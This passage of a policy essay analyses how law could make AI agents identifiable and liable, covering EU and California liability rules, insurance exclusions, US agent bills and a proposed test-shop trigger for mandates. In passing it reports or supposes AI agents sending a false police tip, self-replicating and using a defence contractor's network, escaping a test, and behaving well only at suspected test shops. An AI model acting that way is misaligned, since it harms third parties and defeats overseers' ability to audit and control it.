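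Losses are harder to shift outside payments. The Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic when a Claude model sent them a false tip, and no payment to withhold. Arbel and colleagues argue that market demand for identification can't protect strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, who never had the chance to ask for a credential. They also note that some counterparties prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Only the law can shift losses in these cases, and someone must still find the responsible party first.

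### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains several of these rules. It replaces the 1985 product liability directive and explicitly counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as a manufacturer, so the procurement service would too if it sells the agent under its own brand. The AI company could also be liable if its model is a defective component. Neither can avoid liability by blaming a later software update if the update was within the manufacturer's control.

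The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

- If the victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the case is excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both once the victim shows that they are likely.
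- If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The outcome for a deployer that kept no logs is also unclear, because the deployer may have no evidence to disclose. The victim might then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. The directive therefore doesn't directly penalise missing records, and a court could treat a company that never kept logs more leniently than one that refuses to disclose them.

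The directive also puts pressure on sellers to know their suppliers. If a victim can't identify a liable company established in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable. The same applies to an online marketplace if it gives an average consumer the impression that it is the seller or controls the seller. An app store that sells purchasing agents therefore has a reason to find out who makes them. But this helps only a victim who already knows which product harmed her and where it came from, so it wouldn't help the stationer find out whose agent placed the order.

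Staying hidden also doesn't use up the three years a victim has to sue, because they begin only once she knows, or reasonably should know, who is liable. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, so a manufacturer still escapes liability if nobody can trace the agent to it before then.

The directive's biggest limit is the kind of harm it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. The stationer is a business that lost money on returned pens, so it can't claim under the directive and has to rely on contract or ordinary national law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

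A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission put forward in 2022, might have helped businesses because it covered fault-based claims, including those by companies. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by agents therefore still have to rely on the national rules of the 27 member states.

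### California's rule on the autonomy defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The rule is narrower than strict liability. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether others were at fault. For example, the procurement service could argue that the office manager typed "40 boxes" herself.

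The law also doesn't help a victim find the defendant, and it may slightly increase the advantage of staying hidden. Suppose the autonomy defence used to succeed in one case in ten. The service's expected bill would then have been 18 without IDs and 81 with them, a difference of 63. Without the defence, the bills are 20 and 90, a difference of 70. Any rule that makes it easier to win against a known defendant has this side effect unless it also penalises being untraceable. The European presumptions have this effect too.

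### Deployers that cannot pay

Raising damages fivefold doesn't further deter a company that can't pay even the original amount. In 1986, the legal economist Steven Shavell called such parties judgment-proof and showed that they have too little reason to take care or to buy liability insurance, because part of the loss will fall on somebody else.

Suppose the service's yearly harm of 100 comes from a 10% chance of one accident that costs 1,000. If the service owns only 200, its expected payment is 18 with IDs (10% × 90% × 200) and 4 without them (10% × 20% × 200). Multiplying the damages by five changes nothing, because victims can't collect more than 200. The multiplier makes IDs worthwhile only if the service owns more than 4,500, four and a half times the cost of the accident.

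Small operators with dangerous agents are therefore the hardest to influence with damages. One answer is to let victims collect from someone with more money. Under the European Union directive, each company liable for the same damage can be required to pay the full amount, so a victim could claim everything from a large model developer if its component was defective. Member states may also use compensation schemes when the liable companies are insolvent.

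People who run agents on their own computers are even harder to hold liable. They may have few assets, no platform has a record of their identity, and the open-source exclusion may protect whoever wrote the software. California's law applies to anyone who "used" an AI system, so a home user can't cite the agent's autonomy as a defense, but the victim must first identify that user.

### Which agent caused the harm?

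Even a solvent deployer with good records may not know which of its agents did what. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a homeowner in 2030 who asks Claude to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and consults a GPT model, while small Qwen models survey nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen copies no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy of Claude that approved the route.

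The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals. Thick identity is hard to establish because agents can work in swarms, combine models from several companies, copy themselves and disappear within minutes. Developers can also replace an agent's parts one by one, and nobody can read its goals directly.

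How the law counts agents could affect liability. Suppose a deployer loses safe harbour protection once an agent causes three incidents, and 17 copies of an agent cause two each. If the law counts each copy separately, the deployer is still protected after all 34 incidents. If it counts the copies as one agent, the protection ends at the third incident.

Thin identity is enough for the stationer's refund, because the procurement service has to pay no matter which copy placed the order. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will also need thick identity because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. They compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If everyone blames Anna for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment never deters Betty. A penalty for AI agents would likewise have to fall on whatever has the goals that led to the harm.

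One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a registered company that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold money and sign every action with its own credential, so a victim could sue the A-corp and find its owners, and courts wouldn't have to count the AI copies inside it. The agents in charge would need the company's money and computing power to reach their goals, so they would be careful about which other agents could use them. Badly organised A-corps would run out of money.

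This part of the argument is speculative. Arbel and colleagues built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but the simulation doesn't show that groups of agents would organise themselves into stable companies. An agent that runs for only an hour to buy pens may also have little reason to care whether its A-corp goes bankrupt next year.

An A-corp would reward owners for being traceable by giving them limited liability, so they could normally lose only what they had put into it. With the same 10% chance of an accident that costs 1,000, an owner with 1,000 in assets who puts 50 into an A-corp would expect to pay 4.5, compared with 20 for an untraceable agent without one. The owner adopts the A-corp, but victims receive, on average, less than a quarter of what they would have received without it. If the law required about 220 in capital or insurance, the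 two expected payments would be roughly equal. Arbel and colleagues don't set an amount, but they note that courts can already make owners pay personally if they underfund a company.

They also suggest joint liability for counterparties that fail to verify an agent's credentials. At present, a shop that doesn't check saves the expense and avoids blame for what it would have found. Joint liability would remove that advantage, but it could be harsh on small shops while agents can still pass for people. The stationer might have to pay for failing to check a visitor that looked like an ordinary customer using Chrome.

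### What insurers cover

Insurers could help pay damages that judgment-proof deployers cannot, and might also demand better records. So far, many of their published changes remove cover for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes one that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy. The exclusion defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code, which would include most current agents.

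The insurer Berkley has introduced its own exclusion, which it calls "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Other policies may still pay for some losses. Jones Day mentions cyber and property insurance for business interruptions, and the law firm Fenwick notes that policies for technology errors could cover software failures. Fenwick also reports that insurers are replacing this implicit cover with explicit terms, which more often exclude losses than cover them.

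Nobody knows yet how common the exclusions will become. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms couldn't say how many insurers had adopted them. Carrier Management (2026) expects a clearer picture once companies start renewing their policies.

Verisk's exclusion depends on whether generative AI caused the loss, so a deployer gains nothing under it by making its agents traceable. An insurer that covers agents may prefer ones that victims can't trace, because it pays only for harm that somebody traces to its customer. With the figures used earlier, it would expect to pay 20 a year for an agent without an ID and 90 for one with an ID, so it would charge more for the traceable agent. Good logs could reduce this difference by helping the insurer reject false claims or recover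 money from a supplier. Fivefold damages would reverse it if the policy covered the extra damages, but many places don't allow insurance against punitive damages.

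## Whether to mandate adoption, and when

Damages affect a deployer only after its agent has done harm and a victim has found out whose agent it was. A mandate binds a company before any harm occurs. Lawmakers can impose the mandate on any of several parties, and each choice removes a different obstacle to adoption.

### Whom a mandate can bind

A duty on agents to identify themselves falls in practice on their deployers. The penalty for concealment makes passing an agent off as a person less attractive. But a deployer can evade the duty by concealing the agent and hoping nobody notices, or by running it from a country the regulator can't reach. If sites can still block every agent that identifies itself, deployers that comply also lose business to those that don't.

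The law can instead require certain services, such as banks and phone companies, to ask agents for an ID. This helps where a service would never recover the cost of verification because most of the benefit goes to others. In the earlier model, such a site would have recovered its costs only if 150% of agents signed, which is impossible. But a bank can ask for an ID only if it knows it is dealing with an agent, and an agent that logs in with an employee's password appears to be that employee. Deployers can also split payments to stay below a size limit. If the bank has to ask for an ID above €1,000, an agent can pay a €4,000 bill in five instalments of €800.

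Requiring developers to build a common standard into their products would lower the cost of adoption and reduce fragmentation. If signing cost a deployer €200 a year instead of €2,000, the deployer would benefit once 2% of sites verified signatures, instead of 20%. However, a developer could comply but leave the feature switched off, and anyone who modifies an open-source agent could remove it.

Large platforms may have a commercial reason to keep out other companies' agents or refuse their IDs. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reports that some technology companies fear losing advertising revenue if fewer people visit. Better IDs don't remove that fear, but the law could require platforms to accept rivals' agents despite it. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares such a requirement to a 1968 US decision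 that made telephone monopolies let customers attach other companies' devices. But a platform can comply slowly or find security reasons to refuse. Goodman notes that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar duties against Meta and Apple.

Governments can also commit to buying only agents that carry IDs. This gives deployers a reason to sign before any shop verifies signatures. If government contracts persuaded deployers with 35% of all agents to sign everything, the share of signed agents would pass the 30% threshold for sites in the earlier model. A supplier could avoid the rule by selling signed agents to governments and anonymous ones to everyone else, so the rule would have to cover all of the supplier's agents.

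### European and Singaporean rules

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (Dent, 2026) reported the next day that the rules were enforceable across the bloc. Article 50(1) requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If the procurement service's agent phones the stationer about a delivery, the person who answers must be made aware that the caller is an AI.

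The article requires no disclosure if the same agent fills in the stationer's checkout page, because the agent then deals only with software. Even on the phone, the agent doesn't have to reveal whose agent it is. Chan and colleagues suggested in their 2025 paper that an identifier could become part of the required disclosure.

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. An agent that buys pens would not normally count as high-risk. Even if it did, the logging duties wouldn't give the stationer a right to see the records.

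Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, keep people accountable for them and give each agent an identity tied to someone responsible. The framework is voluntary and mostly concerns how a deployer manages its own agents, so a deployer could follow it carefully and still send a seller an anonymous order.

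### Senator Warner's registry

US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give large platforms a way to check agents automatically. Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion the same day, and that Warner cited the intrusion in support of the bill. But a registry of consumer agents would probably not have identified agents that had escaped from a test.

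The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft, would cover platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Each platform would have to maintain an interface where a user's chosen agent could act on the same terms as the user. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent used the interface. A platform could refuse an agent on security grounds, but it would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could also appeal.

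The draft therefore rewards agents for identifying themselves. In the earlier example, an agent facing a 10% detection rate did better by concealing itself when sites blocked 40% of identified agents, but did better by identifying itself when they blocked only 10%. A right of access could make identification the better choice without any penalty for concealment.

*Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the registry as a list of "trusted, secure AI agents", but the draft legislation would not ensure that listed agents meet that description. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, but access would depend on registering, not on passing the evaluation. The draft also bars certifiers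 that get most of their revenue from any single provider, but a certifier paid by 50 providers would meet that condition and still depend on the companies it checks.

According to CyberScoop, the FTC could remove a provider from the list but couldn't bar platforms from dealing with it. The draft lets platforms refuse unregistered agents but doesn't require them to.

The stationer's own website is far too small for these rules to apply. An agent would have to keep real-time records, but only its user would have a right to see them, and the user could order the agent to delete them. The draft's procedure would let users, large platforms and agents complain to the FTC, but it doesn't mention small shops. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the introduced bill doesn't allocate losses when an agent acts without authorisation. It also doesn't address agents that control a user's browser, as Perplexity's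 Comet does.

The bill does little for remediation. Under the June draft, a group of federal agencies would develop proposals on harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents.

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) relies on penalties instead of access. Its definition of a bot includes AI agents. It would prohibit using a bot that hasn't disclosed its identity and purpose if the bot is likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation, and intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI. The FTC could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could also sue.

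Unlike Warner's bill, this one would cover agents that visit the stationer's website. But a bot could identify itself with a user-agent string, which anyone can copy, and the bill doesn't require it to name its deployer. The bill also gives the FTC no power to issue regulations, so the agency couldn't use it to require signatures later.

The penalty could be large enough to change deployers' behaviour. In the earlier example, with each task worth $1 and a 10% detection rate, deployers do better by having their agents identify themselves if the average penalty exceeds $2.50 per detected visit. If each visit counted as a violation, the FTC would reach that average by collecting the full $53,000 for about one in 21,000 detected visits. If sites blocked every agent that identified itself, the average penalty would have to exceed $8.50, or one full penalty for about every 6,200 detected visits.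 The FTC could achieve these rates against a large US company, but not against an operator it can't find.

The bill does nothing to stop sites from blocking agents that obey it. According to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*, the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, wrote the bill. The Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* tells publishers that the bill would give them the tools to block bad bots. Publishers have good reasons to want control over their content, but deployers that expect to be blocked will look for ways around the rule.

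New York's legislature passed a similar bill limited to news sites. The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* also includes AI agents in its definition of a crawler. PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026) reports that the bill cleared the Assembly on 5 June and went to Governor Kathy Hochul to sign or veto.

The table shows what each measure would tell the stationer's checkout software about the agent that ordered 40 boxes of pens.

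| Measure | Status | What the checkout would learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applicable since August 2026 | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, logging duties | Law; Commission proposed a delay | Nothing |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary, published January 2026 | Nothing, unless the deployer chooses to disclose |
| AI AGENT Act | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 | Nothing on the stationer's own site |
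| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 | The bot's stated identity and purpose, without proof |
| New York's crawler bill | Sent to the governor in June 2026 | Nothing, because it covers only news sites |

Both federal bills lapse if they haven't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

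### What waiting could cost

In the earlier model, a market where nobody signs or verifies can stay that way indefinitely, even if everyone would gain from full adoption. But Cloudflare, AWS and others began to support request signing without a mandate, which is good evidence against requiring operators' signatures everywhere right away. It is much weaker evidence against mandating incident reporting or rollbacks between companies, because these bring intermediaries no comparable commercial benefit.

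Waiting may also reduce the influence that sites have over agents. Chan and colleagues point out that a site could close a separate channel for agents during an attack without shutting out human customers. But agents that can shop through ordinary pages have less reason to use such a channel.

This argument is weaker for payments and phone calls. Even an agent that imitates a person perfectly in a browser needs a payment company to move money and a phone company to place a call. Lawmakers can impose a mandate on those companies as easily next year as this year. Lawmakers are losing influence fastest over ordinary browsing, where a mandate is also hardest to enforce.

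If lawmakers wait, a poor scheme may become too common to replace, but a law that names today's protocol could also lock one in. They could instead require a result, for example that a shop can find out which organisation is responsible for an agent. Companies might then meet the requirement in incompatible ways, so somebody would still have to choose a common format and update it. Warner's draft gives NIST 180 days to identify open protocols or, if none exist, publish model standards. That deadline is short, given that NIST's own identity project was still at the planning stage in November 2026.

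Laws also take time to apply. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duty to disclose AI use began two years later. If purchases by agents doubled every year, a law with the same delay would begin to apply when agents were making four times as many purchases as when it entered into force. If lawmakers wait for serious harm before they start, protection will therefore come considerably later than the harm.

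The amount of harm agents already cause is less clear. In support of the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, Representative Valerie Foushee's office (2026) points out that bots account for more than half of web traffic. That figure covers all bots, including search crawlers, so it doesn't measure how often AI agents cause harm.

### What acting too early could cost

A mandate could require technology that doesn't exist yet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites surveys that found agent communication protocols immature in security, identity and interoperability. Goodman thinks Warner's draft would require more than current tools can deliver, including reliable records of why an agent acted. She argues that the draft could still succeed, because government can push technical progress if it has the institutions to do so. But a deadline is more likely to work for a tool that engineers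 nearly have than for one they don't know how to build. Signatures that identify an operator's web domain already work, so lawmakers could require them long before they require records of why an agent acted.

Compliance also tends to cost small companies more per customer. If it costs €20,000 a year regardless of company size, a service with ten customers pays €2,000 per customer and one with 10,000 pays €2. Supporters of a mandate can answer that large intermediaries already decide which agents get access, and that a law could give small operators a right of appeal. Warner's draft includes such a right for access to large platforms. But it also treats a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so she would have to register with the FTC before her agent could use a platform's interface.

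Her case also shows why anonymity matters, because an ID that only one person uses can identify her. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Attackers could also use leaked activity logs to find valuable agents to target, then plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents often visit. If someone copies an ID, investigators who rely on it too heavily may accuse an innocent user.

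Confidential identity binding, in which a trusted third party holds the name of the person behind an agent, could reduce these risks. It hides a whistleblower's name from the site but not from a government that can compel the third party to disclose it. A universal duty to link agents to named people would therefore be hard to justify, especially for reading and publishing. A duty to reveal only that a visitor is an agent would intrude much less on privacy.

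Some operators will ignore any rule. Adoption could still reach critical mass, because 80% compliance would be well above the model's 30% threshold for sites. But the agents that remain anonymous may cause most of the damage. Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents a year. In 900, an ordinary company's agent makes a mistake that costs €200, and in the other 100, a criminal's agent causes a loss of €20,000. If the rule identifies the agent in 80% of the mistakes and none of the crimes, it covers 72% of incidents but less than 7% of losses.

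A mandate on services may work better against foreign and self-hosted agents than a mandate on the agents themselves. A criminal abroad can ignore a US disclosure law but may still need a US bank or phone line to reach victims. The bank can ask for an ID wherever the agent runs, but it will still miss an agent that uses a stolen password, so it still needs its other fraud checks.

### Requirements only for high-stakes uses

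In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, rather than a universal requirement. Services could slow down agents without IDs instead of refusing them.

The paper illustrates the benefit of IDs with scam calls. A user tells an agent to call potential victims, and the agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers. Each sub-agent gives the phone company an ID that links back to the original agent, and the company stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links and ask the deployers for their logs, with a warrant if necessary. The paper acknowledges that police could instead ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

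A scammer could also choose deployers that don't issue IDs, and Chan and colleagues suggest that phone companies could respond by requiring an ID for access. Limiting calls from lines without an ID might be enough. Suppose a phone company allows 20 calls a day from a line without an ID and 2,000 from a line with one. A scammer making 100,000 calls a day would then need 5,000 lines without IDs, compared with 50 with them. Most people would never notice the limit, and the phone company wouldn't have to work out which callers are agents. Call centres staffed by people would need another way to qualify for the higher limit.

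Payments are harder because a person may also make a single large purchase. The bank would need some other sign that an agent is paying. It would have one if it issued the temporary card number specifically for agents, but not if the office manager gave the agent her own card.

The limit also determines who gets protection. The order for 40 boxes of pens at €30 a box comes to €1,200, so a €1,000 limit would cover it and a €5,000 limit wouldn't, although the stationer would have the same problem either way. Narrow requirements leave most everyday mistakes to voluntary systems. They can also miss serious harm that involves no spending. A rule about contacting people would cover the false tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police only if the rule included web forms.

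I think this is still a better starting point than a duty on every agent at every website, because payment and phone companies already keep customer records and regulators already know where to find these companies.

### A trigger set in advance

For everyday purchases, lawmakers could pass a law now requiring adoption only if voluntary adoption falls short. Companies would know the rule in advance, and lawmakers would not have to write one in a hurry after an accident.

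It is safer to trigger a mandate based on whether shops can trace agents than on the number of harmful incidents. A regulator can count an incident as an agent's fault only if somebody discovers that an agent was involved. The worse attribution is, the fewer incidents the regulator will count, so a duty triggered by incident counts might never begin where it is most needed.

Suppose a regulator sets up test shops that look ordinary and places orders at them through all the main purchasing agents. After each order, the regulator reports a mistake using only the information the shop received. An agent passes if someone who can stop the agent replies within two working days. This tests attribution and part of remediation without favouring any particular protocol. The regulator then weights each agent's result by its share of all purchases made by agents.

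| Agent product | Share of purchases | Result | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | Passes | 35 points |
| B | 25% | Fails | 0 points |
| C | 15% | Passes | 15 points |
| All others | 25% | Products with a fifth of these purchases pass | 5 points |

The total is 55%. Suppose the law sets a target of 60%, and the regulator runs the test in January and July 2028. If the score is below 60% both times, then from January 2029 payment companies must ask for an ID whenever a card issued for an agent is used to spend more than €200. If the agent has none, the payment company holds the payment for an hour and sends the cardholder a message with a button to cancel. If the score reaches 60% in either test, this duty doesn't begin, but the regulator repeats the pair of tests every year.

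The target is twice the model's 30% threshold for sites because the model probably understates how hard verification is. Shops must keep paying for their existing bot detection while many agents remain unsigned. A real regulator would need to measure those costs before setting a target.

In this example, B could raise the score to 80% by itself, so it would have a strong reason to improve its agent if it wanted to avoid the duty. But B might prefer the duty if it would burden smaller rivals more than B. The duty would then begin unless smaller products with another 5% of all purchases started to pass. The law could reduce this problem by starting the duty earlier for any large product that fails. Developers might also make their agents identify themselves only at suspected test shops, so the regulator would have to keep its test shops secret and replace them often.

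The regulator could also prevent the duty from starting by never running the tests. Goodman points out that the FTC has become less independent since *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. The law could guard against such inaction by making the duty begin in January 2029 unless the regulator has published results that meet the target.
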